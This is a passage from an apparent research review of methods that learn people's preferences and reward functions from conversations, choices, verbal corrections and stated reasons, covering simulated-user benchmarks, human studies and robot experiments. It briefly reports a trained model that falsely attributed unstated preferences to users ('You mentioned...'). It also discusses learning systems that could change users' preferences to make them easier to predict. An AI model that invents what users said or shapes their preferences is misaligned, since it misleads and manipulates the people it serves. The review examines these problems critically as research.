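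Kobalczyk and colleagues also wrote the user's opening message themselves. In one problem, utility is closeness to a target, and the opening message includes that target, which reveals nearly the whole function before LILO's first question. After eight rounds on this problem, LILO reached a utility of 0.69, compared with 0.54 for a method that received exact utilities. The two methods tied on two other utility functions that used the same measurements. The opening message may explain part of LILO's advantage on the first problem, although one of the other opening messages also revealed useful thresholds. In the room-comfort problems, the opening message says only that the user wants to be comfortable.

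The scores came from the exact utility function, so they did not depend on a judge's opinion. The comparison methods also received perfect feedback, which makes the test fairer, but they got no opening message.

### When more questions make the recommendation worse

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that chooses among several kinds of question before recommending one of 75 investment portfolios. The assistant estimates the investor's reward weights with 200 weighted guesses. It first looks for the dimensions the investor cares about, such as risk or sustainability. It can then ask the investor to compare two portfolios, say which of two dimensions matters more, or confirm a rule such as a maximum level of risk. If the investor types freely, a language model scores how strongly the remark supports or opposes each dimension, and the assistant uses these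 scores to update its guesses.

GUIDE measures information gain over rankings of the portfolios, not over the weights. Two investors with different weights but the same ranking count as the same, so the assistant has no reason to ask a question that only tells them apart. This measure is closer to the value of information, but a question can still score well by settling the order of portfolios the investor would never buy.

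The program also records whether each type of question has recently reduced the uncertainty as predicted, and gives less weight to types that have not.

The table shows the average regret of the recommendation. OPEN is an earlier system that asks only for comparisons and gets its features from a language model. After finding the relevant dimensions, the middle version of GUIDE also asks only for comparisons.

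| Turn | OPEN | GUIDE, comparisons only | GUIDE, all question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

The full version is slightly ahead until turn 5, but by turn 15 its regret has doubled and is three times that of the simpler version. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a late question of a neglected type can look informative and then worsen an estimate that was already good. If the answers were truthful and GUIDE interpreted them correctly, extra answers should not make its recommendations worse on average. The rise in regret therefore suggests that GUIDE misinterprets some kinds of answer. In ordinary use it would stop once its ranking settled, but the experiment ran every method for 15 turns.

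Tiwari and colleagues attribute the low initial regret partly to prior knowledge taken from a national survey of investors, but their ablations give little support for this. A comparisons-only version with neither the survey nor the search for dimensions started with a regret of 0.442, and adding the survey alone gave 0.444. Regret fell to 0.279 only when they also added the search. They didn't test the search without the survey, so the survey may still help in combination with it.

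Claude Sonnet 5 played the five investors, including a cautious retiree and a young person seeking growth. For each investor, it received a description, an opening message and hidden weights, which it had to express as qualitative preferences without disclosing them. The same weights determined the investor's choices and the regret. Since both the investor and GUIDE use linear utility functions, the test doesn't measure how well the method would handle someone whose utility function isn't linear.

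Tiwari and colleagues also compared GUIDE with two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7, that were prompted to ask questions without any of GUIDE's methods. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors and was competitive for the other three.

### Users who come back

Each of these conversations ends after one recommendation or one tuning problem. In MultiSessionCollab, a simulated user returns for many sessions of maths and programming help, with the same preferences about how the assistant should work. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a system called VARS on 60 user profiles, with 60 sessions each.

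VARS doesn't choose questions. A small language model reads the conversation and stores each preference it finds as a condition and an action, such as showing every step when solving algebra. It errs on the side of storing too much. In a separate test, it found 97.5% of the preferences, but only 38% of what it extracted was correct. General preferences go straight into the assistant's prompt, up to a limit of ten. For the rest, VARS has to decide which stored notes matter for the current request, and scores each one with

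score = relevance to the request + z · v

Here v is a list of numbers representing the note, and z is one representing the user. The second term has the same form as the linear reward θ · φ but applies to notes instead of flights. VARS therefore learns which of a user's preferences are worth recalling, and the language model acts on them.

The list z has a long-term part that persists between sessions and a short-term part that resets to zero each session. Both change after every reply, based on the user's next message. Words such as "thanks" or "continue" count as positive, and those such as "incorrect" or "redo" count as negative. If the message changes the subject, VARS reduces the reward, since it is less clear what the user thought of the reply. A positive reward moves z towards the notes the assistant just used, and a negative one moves it away.

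The user may also be complaining about a mistake in the algebra rather than a forgotten preference, so VARS uses a rule of thumb to decide how much to update after a strong complaint. If none of the retrieved notes resembled the request, it scales the update by 0.9, because it probably retrieved the wrong notes. If a relevant note was there, it scales the update by 0.2, because the reply itself is more likely at fault. Without this rule, the user lists grew far too large and drifted in the wrong direction.

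VARS solved about as many tasks as a strong alternative that writes reflections on past sessions and reuses them, but fewer of its conversations timed out and it required less effort from the user. Those gains may be specific to this kind of user. The benchmark gives a language model a detailed set of style preferences and has it enforce them in every session, so the assistant does worse when it forgets one. Answers to the maths problems can be checked against known solutions, but timeouts and effort depend on how the simulated user behaves. VARS would get no signal from a user who fixed the formatting themselves without mentioning it.

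### Answers from a fixed profile

The effect of a simulator's instructions is clearest when researchers change them. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) uses a simulated user that answers only from a fixed profile, and includes an ablation in which the simulated user contradicts that profile.

The CLIPR system handles requests that several actions would satisfy. For example, iced green tea, water and coffee would all satisfy a request for a drink with a sandwich, but the user may always want cold drinks. CLIPR starts with a few sample requests and their possible actions, without being told which actions the user would prefer. A language model finds differences between the actions, such as temperature or sweetness, where the user's preference is still unclear, and asks about them. Once it judges that it has enough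 information, it writes a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold", and follows them in later decisions.

After each decision, the user accepts the action or names the one they wanted. CLIPR prompts the user for more information only when its accuracy falls well below its past average. It then adopts any new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions made since the last update. This helps prevent one confusing answer from overwriting rules that were working.

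Averaged over several language models, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83%, 48% and 67% of the time on three datasets. The same models scored 50%, 28% and 31% with no information about the user. But on the first dataset, showing a model some examples with the user's preferred actions worked about as well, at 82.8%. Asking had a larger advantage on the other two.

Hyk and Saisubramanian found that CLIPR could recover from contradictory initial rules. Their test is harder than most, because a fixed and truthful simulator doesn't give misleading answers. But the later corrections in their simulations come from the correct labels, so CLIPR can check its rules against perfect feedback even when the conversation was misleading. Correcting the rules would be harder with people like Qiu and colleagues' participants, who often made choices that contradicted their own ratings. Hyk and Saisubramanian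 also assume that preferences stay stable, and they designed the updates to repair misunderstandings rather than follow changes of mind. CLIPR did outperform the alternatives in their study with 30 people, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the simulator.

Training with an overly helpful simulator can also give an assistant bad habits. Bose and colleagues trained one of their question-asking models with a cooperative user, who added a sentence or two of explanation to each answer. The model learned to begin its questions with "You mentioned", followed by preferences the user had never mentioned. In the published example, the simulated user never objects. It says it has no strong preference or leaves the matter to the assistant, so nothing in the conversation discourages the model from inventing preferences. A person would be more likely to ask what the assistant was talking about.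 Bose and colleagues therefore used the passive user for their main results, but testing only with users who volunteer nothing doesn't measure how well an assistant understands volunteered information.

These experiments can show that an algorithm recovers a preference that already exists, stays the same, and is expressed as the simulator's instructions prescribe. This is a useful minimum standard, and the trained question-asker that did worse than assuming an average user failed to meet it. But a simulated user can look up its answer to any question about its preferences, whereas a real traveller who has never considered whether they would pay $80 to avoid a stop in Denver has to work out an answer on the spot, and may give a different one next week.

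## Studies of people describing their own preferences

Studies of people's own preferences have to compare the inferred reward with something else the person does or says, because researchers cannot look up whether it is correct. A traveller who decides on the spot that avoiding a stop in Denver is worth $80, for example, may not have a fixed set of weights behind that answer.

### What stands in for the true reward

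The usual test is whether the reward model predicts the person's later choices. This is the closest thing to held-out accuracy, but the choices include the person's own slips. Suppose a traveller choosing between two options gives their considered answer 85% of the time and slips at random otherwise. A model with the right weights would score 85%. If the researchers asked every question twice, the two answers would match 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, and they could work back from that figure to the 85% ceiling. Without repeated questions, they couldn't tell whether a score of 75% came from errors in the model or inconsistency in the person's answers. The later choices also tend to come minutes after the questions, so they are better evidence of how well the model captures the person's current preferences than of what the person will want next month.

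Another approach is to ask people how well the model seems to know them. For instance, *PRISM-X*, a 2026 experiment on personalised language models, collects rankings, ratings from 0 to 100 and how much people would pay for each model. Such ratings can capture things that a list of test choices leaves out, but people may approve of a description because it is plausible or flattering.

Researchers can also check whether a person's answers agree with each other. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), participants rated how much they wanted each attribute of a scenario to rise or fall, and the researchers turned the ratings into a value function. In 224 of 370 completed trials, the participant's first choice differed from the option this function ranked highest. The researchers dropped those trials and kept only those in which the ratings matched the first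 choice. As in Qiu and colleagues' study of flight preferences, a mismatch may reflect carelessness or just the crudeness of five-point ratings. Even people whose answers are consistent can be wrong about what they will enjoy.

### Asking questions instead of waiting for a description

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model learns more by questioning people than by reading what they write about themselves. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes, then read the transcript and predicted their answers to new cases. The topics were which online articles the person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings look like valid email addresses. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked yes-or-no questions, asked open-ended questions,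 or invented edge cases for the person to judge. Another group had five minutes to write a paragraph describing their preferences. The study had 388 participants, about 20 to 30 for each combination of method and topic.

The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. Questioning beat the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, though the bread topic had too few people to be sure. People generally found the questions no harder than writing, and often easier.

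The paragraphs did badly partly because people overrated them. People who had written about their taste in articles rated their coverage of the topic at 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered the rating to 3.9 after they saw the test cases. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu". An assistant that asks a user to describe their preferences in full will probably get a description with similar gaps, and the user won't know about them.

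While judging the test cases, participants could look back at what they had said earlier. Li and colleagues told them to ignore it if it conflicted with their intuition, but could not check whether they did. A participant who sticks to an earlier answer to be consistent makes the learner look more accurate than it is, so the design favours every method that leaves a transcript.

GATE's learner also never showed people its conclusions, so they could not correct them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) let participants see and correct what the learner had inferred. Participants made 20 choices, either between two actions in a moral dilemma or between two films. After each choice, a screen listed three inferences, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". Some participants could confirm or remove each inference, while others could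 change its strength on a five-level scale.

The inferences concern ten features, which a language model found by listing reasons for choosing each option and grouping the reasons into themes. The learner then looks for the weights θ that minimise

−Σ log P(choice | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the person's choices under the Bradley–Terry model, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls the weights towards θ̄, the weights implied by the inferences the person confirmed or edited, so μ determines how much the person's words influence the result relative to their choices.

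The table compares this learner with one that used the same ten features and the same choices but ignored the words. The last column gives participants' average preference on a six-point scale for the summary of their tastes that used their feedback. A positive number means they preferred that summary on average.

| Task | Feedback | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for the summary |
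|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Confirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas | Choose a level | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Confirm or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films | Choose a level | +2.6 | +1.37 |

The best result, 4.5 points, is nearly one more correct prediction in 20. In the third row, people clearly preferred a summary that brought no gain in accuracy. The accuracy figures use settings that Wojtowicz and colleagues tuned afterwards, whereas participants rated summaries made with the original settings. The original settings understated the gain in accuracy, so people were probably rating models that predicted slightly worse than the table suggests. Participants had just confirmed the statements that went into the summary, so their approval isn't surprising, and a high rating is poor evidence that a reward model will choose well.

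Words helped most when there were few choices to learn from, and the two learners performed more alike as choices accumulated. Restricting the learner to the ten features had a larger effect than the participants' feedback, raising accuracy by 8.1 points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films compared with ten random directions in the same data. Random directions are an easy baseline, though, and on films ten directions chosen by a standard statistical method did about as well as the ten features.

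### Explaining choices about heart transplants

If people's descriptions of their preferences matter most when choices are scarce, they should add little after 40 choices. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this, although its main purpose was to learn how people trade off the goals of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Participants compared two possible outcomes for the whole system, each described by six measures. In one pair, option B gave 0.7 more years of life per donor heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged areas.

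The learner assumed a linear reward with six nonnegative weights and picked each comparison to rule out as many of the remaining possible weight values as it could. The 26 participants, recruited through academic communities, needed 40 comparisons on average, ranging from 17 to 74. Another 22 people gave up after about eight comparisons and are not in the results, so the sample overrepresents patient people.

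Each participant then answered ten more randomly chosen comparisons as a check. The inferred weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, with "too close to call" counted as an error unless the two options had exactly equal rewards. Excluding those answers, accuracy was 80.0%. In most of the errors, the inferred weights gave the two options nearly equal rewards. Accuracy rises to 93.6% if a prediction counts as correct whenever the chosen option's inferred reward was at most 0.1 below the other's. That tolerance would also raise the accuracy of a poor set of weights, so a comparison with the group's average weights would better show how much the method learned about each person.

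Participants could also type a reason for any choice, and 13 did so at least once. Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether a language model that read these reasons could predict the 13 participants' answers better than the linear reward. The basic version read all of the person's comparisons, answers and reasons. The guided version was also given the linear reward's weights and prediction, and was told to override the prediction if the person's reasons contradicted it. The gated version used the linear prediction when the predicted rewards differed by more than 0.1, and the guided language model otherwise. The linear reward alone predicted 82.3% of these participants' answers, more than any of the language model versions.

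| Version | GPT-5.4 mini | Mistral 7B | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.6% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Guided | 72.3% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Gated | 74.6% | 77.7% | 77.7% |

The gap between the linear reward and the best language model is small. Thirteen people with ten comparisons each make 130 predictions, so the linear reward's 82.3% is 107 correct and the language model's 79.2% is 103. The pattern is more informative than the size of the gap, because the guided models were given the linear prediction and their overrides still lowered accuracy overall. The gated version departs from the linear reward only on close pairs, where a person's reasons should be most useful, and it got six to ten fewer predictions right there.

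These results don't show what the explanations added, because that would require running the same language model on the same comparisons with the reasons deleted. The reasons may have helped, and the language models may simply have been bad at combining 40 comparisons across six measures, which a linear formula does well. The task also gave the reasons little to contribute. Someone who writes that they chose B because fewer people die waiting is mostly repeating what the choice already revealed, and a reason that mentioned a seventh consideration could not improve predictions about pairs that differ only in the six. Flights can differ in ways that a fixed set of measures leaves out, so a traveller's reason, such as legroom, may add information.

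The linear reward was also more accurate for the people who wrote reasons (82.3%) than for the other 13 (an implied accuracy of about 69%). Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that these participants were more engaged. Writing a reason might also make people more consistent, but participants chose whether to write one, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

The researchers then averaged the participants' weights and optimised an allocation policy for the averages. In a simulation with historical patients and donors, the policy achieved 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. The score is calculated from the elicited weights, so it is evidence that the optimisation worked, but not that the participants would choose the policy.

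### A dialogue about what counts as respectful

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) let people work out for themselves which features mattered, whereas the transplant study fixed the six measures in advance. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, learns what a person means by a word such as "respectful". In the main experiment, a blue agent moves around a small grid with three other agents. Each agent owns an orchard that covers one quarter of the grid. The blue agent earns points for picking apples but not for picking up garbage.

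The dialogue has four stages:

1. The system sorts a large pool of recordings into clusters of similar behaviour and shows the person the most typical recording from each cluster. The person writes one to three sentences on whether the agent acted respectfully and why.
2. A language model reads these explanations and guesses which features the person is using. It might suggest that the person cares about whether the agent stays in its own orchard, then ask whether it also matters if the agent picks up garbage or takes other agents' apples. The person replies, and can go back and explain the first recordings again if their view has changed.
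3. The system finds the recording in a second pool that it is least sure how to label, and asks the person to explain that one. In principle it repeats this until it is confident about the whole pool, but the experiments allowed only one round.
4. The language model becomes the reward model. Its prompt contains the whole conversation and a new recording in text form. If "respectful" is a more probable answer than "disrespectful", the reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0.

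This system has no reward weights, so it can't represent how much more respectful one recording is than another. But it can handle rules that no weighted sum of fixed features would capture. For example, some participants cared whether the agent picked up garbage before it took an apple, and some excused an agent for entering an orchard if the orchard's owner had entered the agent's orchard first.

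The orchard study had 21 participants. A second study had nine and used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car will harm somebody whether it stays on course or swerves. After the dialogue, each person labelled 50 cases. Blair and colleagues trained neural networks on 30 of these for comparison and scored every method on the other 20, separately for each person. The table gives the averages.

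| Learner | Orchard | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without the reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Guessing would score about 50% in both columns. The orchard figures are balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the respectful and disrespectful cases.

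The full dialogue beat the version without reflection by 9 points in the orchard, with a confidence interval from 5 to 13. In the Moral Machine the gap was 12 points, but with nine people the interval runs from 4 to 27. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, an earlier and longer account of the same studies, explain that the baseline was run on what the same people had written before the reflection stage, so nobody used it as a separate system. This keeps differences between people out of the comparison, but it also gave the full system more text. Some of the 9 points may come from people answering direct questions about features, whether or not they reflected.

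The dialogue helped little where people agreed. In the Moral Machine, eight of the nine participants wanted to minimise casualties and eight cared whether pedestrians were obeying the law, so a network trained on everyone's labels beat the dialogue by 12 points. The network trained on one person's labels did better still. Participants in the orchard study had very different ideas of respect, so pooling their labels was useless. They used 12 features between them. One person relied on a single feature while three used seven, and only one pair used the same set.

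Blair and colleagues call their method sample-efficient because it needs only four to six examples per person, but it makes less efficient use of participants' time. The Moral Machine dialogue took 18 minutes on average. Labelling 30 cases gave a more accurate model and would take about seven minutes at the participants' average speed. In the orchard task, however, 16 minutes of dialogue did better than about eight minutes of labelling. The language models in these studies date from 2023 or earlier, and a current one would probably make better use of the same conversations.

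### Preferences that form during the conversation

Blair and colleagues added the reflection stage because they doubt that people have ready-made preferences about unfamiliar things. They draw on work in psychology by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, and by Baruch Fischhoff, who argue that people partly construct a preference when asked for it. Their interviews fit this view. Many orchard participants began with a simple idea, such as staying within boundaries, and complicated it as they went. Several said the system's suggestions had made them reconsider, and two of them had come to think about respect in ways new to them. Others kept their original definition throughout.

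A question that changes what the person wants creates a problem for learners that assume fixed preferences, because the answers before and after it describe different weights. Blair and colleagues let people revise their first explanations, and seven of the 21 orchard participants did. But the reward model's prompt still includes the whole conversation, including the abandoned explanations.

It also makes the 9-point gain harder to interpret. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, but the baseline used only what they had written before reflecting. If someone's definition changed in between, the baseline could have matched the old definition perfectly and still lost points.

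Whether such a change is welcome depends on how the conversation caused it. Suppose an assistant asks a traveller about stops, and the traveller remembers a missed connection and decides that they strongly dislike stops. On one interpretation, the question gave the assistant a more accurate preference to learn, because the traveller would have disliked the stop anyway and can now predict that. Blair and colleagues favour this interpretation, and cite consumer research in which people reported their preferences more accurately after reflecting on them.

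On the other reading, the system's question changed the preferences it was meant to learn. A participant who hears that respect might involve picking up garbage may start to mark agents down for leaving it, only because the system brought it up. The reward model has the same suggestion in its prompt, so it predicts the new labels well, and its accuracy partly reflects the system's influence on the participant. Li and colleagues mention earlier research on learning systems that make people's behaviour easier to predict by changing it. Judging an assistant only on how well it predicts its users would reward it for doing this.

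Li and colleagues looked for such a shift. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after answering GPT-4's questions with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph about their preferences, and found no consistent difference. This is evidence against a large shift in one direction, but the comparison could not detect people moving in opposite directions. Writing about one's preferences is also a form of reflection, so both groups had reflected on their preferences before judging the test cases.

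Higher accuracy and interviews in which people describe changing their minds fit both readings, so a different experiment is needed to tell them apart. One group could label the same cases before and after the dialogue, while a control group labels them twice without the dialogue. Comparing the groups would show how much the dialogue changed people's answers beyond the effect of practice, but not whether the new answers were better.

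Randomising the suggestions would give clearer evidence. The system could mention garbage to half of the participants and blocking other agents to the rest, then show everyone the same varied recordings. If each group came to care mainly about the feature it had heard about, the suggestions were creating the preference. If both groups gave a similar mix of definitions, the suggestions were more likely helping people notice what already mattered to them.

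In a follow-up some weeks later, the researchers could also show people the cases where their answers had changed, without revealing which answer came first, and ask which one they stood by. People can grow attached to an idea that somebody else gave them, so this would be weak evidence without the randomised suggestions. When a preference has consequences, researchers can also ask how people feel about the outcome. For example, a traveller who paid $80 to avoid Denver can report afterwards whether they were glad they did. This check isn't possible for the orchard game, because nothing in it affected the participants after they left the room.

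## Robot experiments with verbal corrections, comparisons and reasons

An assistant that books flights picks from a list in which the features of each flight are already filled in. A robot carrying coffee across a table has no such list and can take any of countless paths. The user judges the whole movement, including its speed, how close the cup came to a laptop and whether anything spilled, so a correction like "not like that" could refer to any part of it.

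The robot may also lack the feature the user cares about. Its input is usually camera images and joint positions, which have to be converted into quantities such as the distance to the laptop. Without that distance as a feature, no set of reward weights can represent "keep away from my laptop". But a robot that learns directly from images has thousands of potential features, and with few examples it may pick one that was there by coincidence.

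### One demonstration, two rewards

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a mug along a table. A laptop is 20 cm to the left of the direct path, and the user sits 60 cm to the right of it. The user guides the arm along a path 30 cm further to the right, which passes 50 cm from the laptop and 30 cm from the user. Two reward functions explain this equally well:

| Reward function | Direct path | Demonstrated path | Chance of this demonstration |
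|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop (+1 per 10 cm) | 2 | 5 | 95% |
| Stay close to the user (−1 per 10 cm) | −6 | −3 | 95% |

The last column uses the exp(β · r) formula with β = 1 and assumes that these are the only two paths. The difference matters the next day, when the user sits on the left, 20 cm behind the laptop. The first reward function still scores the outer path higher, but the second now scores the direct one higher, so the robot has a 50% chance of choosing correctly.

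"Stay away from my laptop" settles the matter. From this instruction, the language model in *Masked IRL* would mark only the numbers giving the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant. The reward model then minimises

−Σ log P(demonstration | instruction) + λ · (change in reward when irrelevant numbers change)

To compute the second term, the program adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time. If the noise moves the user 5 cm further away, the reward for staying close to the user falls by 0.5, while the reward for avoiding the laptop stays the same. Both reward functions fit the demonstration, so the penalty determines which one is chosen. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but then a single mistake by the language model would permanently remove important information. With a penalty, strong evidence from the demonstrations can still override the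 mistake.

If the user says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one to work out what the robot should avoid. The demonstrated path is further from the laptop and closer to the user, so the model concludes that the user means the laptop. When several readings fit, the program trains on all of them, including the wrong ones.

The simulated tests used 242 preferences, in which each of five features was wanted, unwanted or irrelevant. *Masked IRL* did up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn rewards from demonstrations and language, and needed as little as 21% of the data. In the simulations, a program with access to the true reward generated the instructions, so they never mentioned the wrong feature.

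### Words that explain a push

Physical corrections are ambiguous in the same way as demonstrations. In an example from Abi Nader and colleagues, a driver steers a semi-autonomous car away from traffic cones, which also brings it closer to a puddle. A learner that uses only the steering infers that the driver dislikes cones and likes puddles.

When a remark comes with the push, the model behind their system, QuickLAP, implies that each weight moves by

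(ΔΦ + μ/σ²_L) / (1/σ²_P + 1/σ²_L)

where ΔΦ is how much the correction changed the feature, μ is the shift proposed by the language model, and σ²_P and σ²_L are the variances of the prior and of the language model's proposal. Suppose the steering raised both the distance from the cones and the closeness to the puddle by 1. With no remark and a prior variance of 1, both weights rise by 1. If the driver also says "Stay far from the cones!", the language model might propose a shift of 2 for the cones, with a variance of 0.25. The cone weight then rises by (1 + 8)/(1 + 4) = 1.8. The remark doesn't concern the puddle, so QuickLAP shrinks that weight's prior variance to, say, 0.01, and the weight rises by only 0.01.

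In simulations with known reward weights, QuickLAP reduced the error in the estimated weights by more than 70% compared with learning from physical corrections alone or combining them with verbal feedback by simple rules. In two user studies, one of which used a gaming steering wheel, people found QuickLAP easier to understand and preferred the behaviour it learned, though these ratings are weak evidence that the learned weights were correct.

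### "Move farther from the stove"

*Masked IRL* and QuickLAP both start with a hand-picked list of features. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) instead train a network to learn features from recordings of a robot. They focus on comparative remarks such as "move farther from the stove", which describe how the next attempt should differ from the last.

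Their system first learns what such remarks mean. Its training data consists of pairs of recordings, A and B, each with a sentence describing how B differs from A. The sentence doesn't say which is better, so "move faster" is a correct label for a faster recording even if the user would hate it. One network turns each recording into a list of numbers φ, and another turns the sentence into a list ψ of the same length. Training raises

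P(sentence fits the change from A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)))

so that ψ comes to point in the direction of the change it describes. On new pairs from two simulated environments, the direction was right 85% and 83% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

To learn a reward, the system shows the user one recording and asks for a remark. It then constructs an imaginary improved recording, φ + ψ, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train the reward model to give it a higher reward than the recording the user saw. The model is also trained to prefer the improved recording to those that other remarks would have produced, because the user could have made those remarks but didn't.

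The second comparison is a simple form of pragmatic inference. With a linear reward, the first comparison implies only that distance from the stove has a positive weight. The second implies that this distance matters more than a feature such as speed, and people usually leave that kind of trade-off out of a description. But a user who has just watched the arm skim a hot pan will mention the pan even if they generally care more about speed. The remark shows which shortcoming was worst in that recording, which depends on the recording as well as the weights.

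The simulated users behaved almost exactly as the second comparison assumes. They were most likely to mention the feature for which moving to the ideal recording would raise the reward most. This makes it unsurprising that adding the comparison helped in simulation and that remarks taught the reward faster than choices between two recordings did, so the study with people is a better test.

In that study, a robot arm had to take a spoon off a wall without passing over a pan on a stove. The researchers trained the networks on 321 recordings and 496 sentences, most of them variations written by GPT. Ten people then took part in two experiments. The researchers assigned most of the preference by telling participants that the arm should pick up the spoon and avoid the pan, but they let participants choose the speed.

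In the first experiment, the robot responded to each remark with a new movement, for up to ten rounds. This is the closest the study comes to a conversation. Some participants were satisfied quickly, while others needed many rounds, possibly because the robot could choose from only 32 recordings and none was what they wanted.

The second experiment compared remarks with choices between two recordings. Each participant answered 20 questions with each method. After every five questions, they rated the recording that the learned reward ranked best. The recordings they commented on were random, so they were not correcting the robot's latest attempt. Ratings over the whole session were significantly higher for remarks (p < 0.05), and the average survey score was 23.9% higher. Participants also needed 11.3% less time per question with remarks, even though they had to type, because they watched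 one recording instead of two. Nine of the ten participants found remarks time-efficient, compared with one for choices, but six found remarks convenient, compared with eight for choices.

Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, extended the system to show the recording with the highest expected information gain, which for remarks can be written as

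H(remark) − average of H(remark | reward function)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second is how unsure the user would be about what to say, averaged over the reward functions the robot still considers possible. The best recording is therefore one that different users would criticise in different ways, with each user sure of what to say.

This worked in simulation, but the evidence from people is weak. In a new study with ten participants and the same spoon task, survey scores were 8.31% higher with the chosen recordings than with random ones, but ratings of the robot's behaviour did not differ significantly. The experiment had little chance of finding a significant difference, because two lists of 20 questions drawn from 32 recordings without repeats must share at least eight recordings, and a random list would share 12 or 13 with the chosen one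 on average.

### Reasons that rule out a coincidence

Participants' reasons could add little in the heart transplant study, where the options differed only on six known measures. Reasons should be more useful when two features always vary together in the comparisons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box big enough for some toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward model can predict every answer from colour alone. A robot using that model then picks the wrong box when the colours are swapped.

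The ReCouPLe method collects a reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". It splits the representation of each recording into a part along the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it. Suppose the preferred recording scores 3 along the reason and 2 on everything else, and the rejected one scores 1 and −1. An ordinary learner uses the total difference of 5. ReCouPLe requires the difference of 2 along the reason to explain the choice by itself. A strict version also pushes the remaining difference of 3 towards zero, while a looser version only requires it to be smaller than the difference along the reason.

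The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the recording with the larger cube in a picking task after the researchers swapped the colours. The models learned from images.

| Learner | Trained on two tasks | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons, each task separately | 17% | 17% |
| No reasons, tasks together | 17% | 53% |
| Reasons as an additional prediction task | 29% | 81% |
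| ReCouPLe, strict | 71% | 96% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 43% | 96% |

The model scored 17%, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to prefer red. All the learners scored at least 83% with the original colours, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

The sentence alone did not fix this, because the network that processes the images has to learn from scratch what a larger cube looks like. In a single task, it could learn to associate "the cube is larger" with red. But the larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the pushing task, and the same reason accompanied both, so only size fits the reason in both tasks. Without reasons, the learner can use a different colour rule for each task. ReCouPLe therefore needs some variety in its training data, and would probably help much less if a user's experience with the robot all came from one task in one room.

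ReCouPLe doesn't need a reason for every choice. When the picking task used numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images, the strict version of ReCouPLe scored 82% with all the reasons and 78% with a quarter of them. The looser version did better when the compared recordings differed in many ways, because the strict version then discards differences that matter.

In these experiments, a program rather than a person chose the preferred recording and gave a reason derived from the true reward function, so the reasons were never rationalisations. If someone picked a box because it was red but said it looked sturdier, ReCouPLe would learn the wrong feature. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy.

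### Letting people choose the criteria

A reason explains a choice the person has already made, but some choices are hard to make. For example, one robot puts toast on a plate with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses a spatula but drops the toast. People may give inconsistent answers when asked which is better overall.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name their own criteria, such as speed or hygiene, and say which of two recordings is better on each. A single reward model takes a recording and the name of a criterion and predicts a score, r(recording | criterion). Training minimizes the sum of the Bradley–Terry losses for all the criteria. Because the model builds on a pretrained vision-language model, it should be able to treat "fast" and "speed" as roughly the same criterion.

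The robot's controller then learns to reproduce recorded movements given their scores. The controller's prompt contains the task followed by a list of scores, such as "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: −2.1". At test time, the operator asks for high scores or a different mix of scores.

| Success rate | Set the table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
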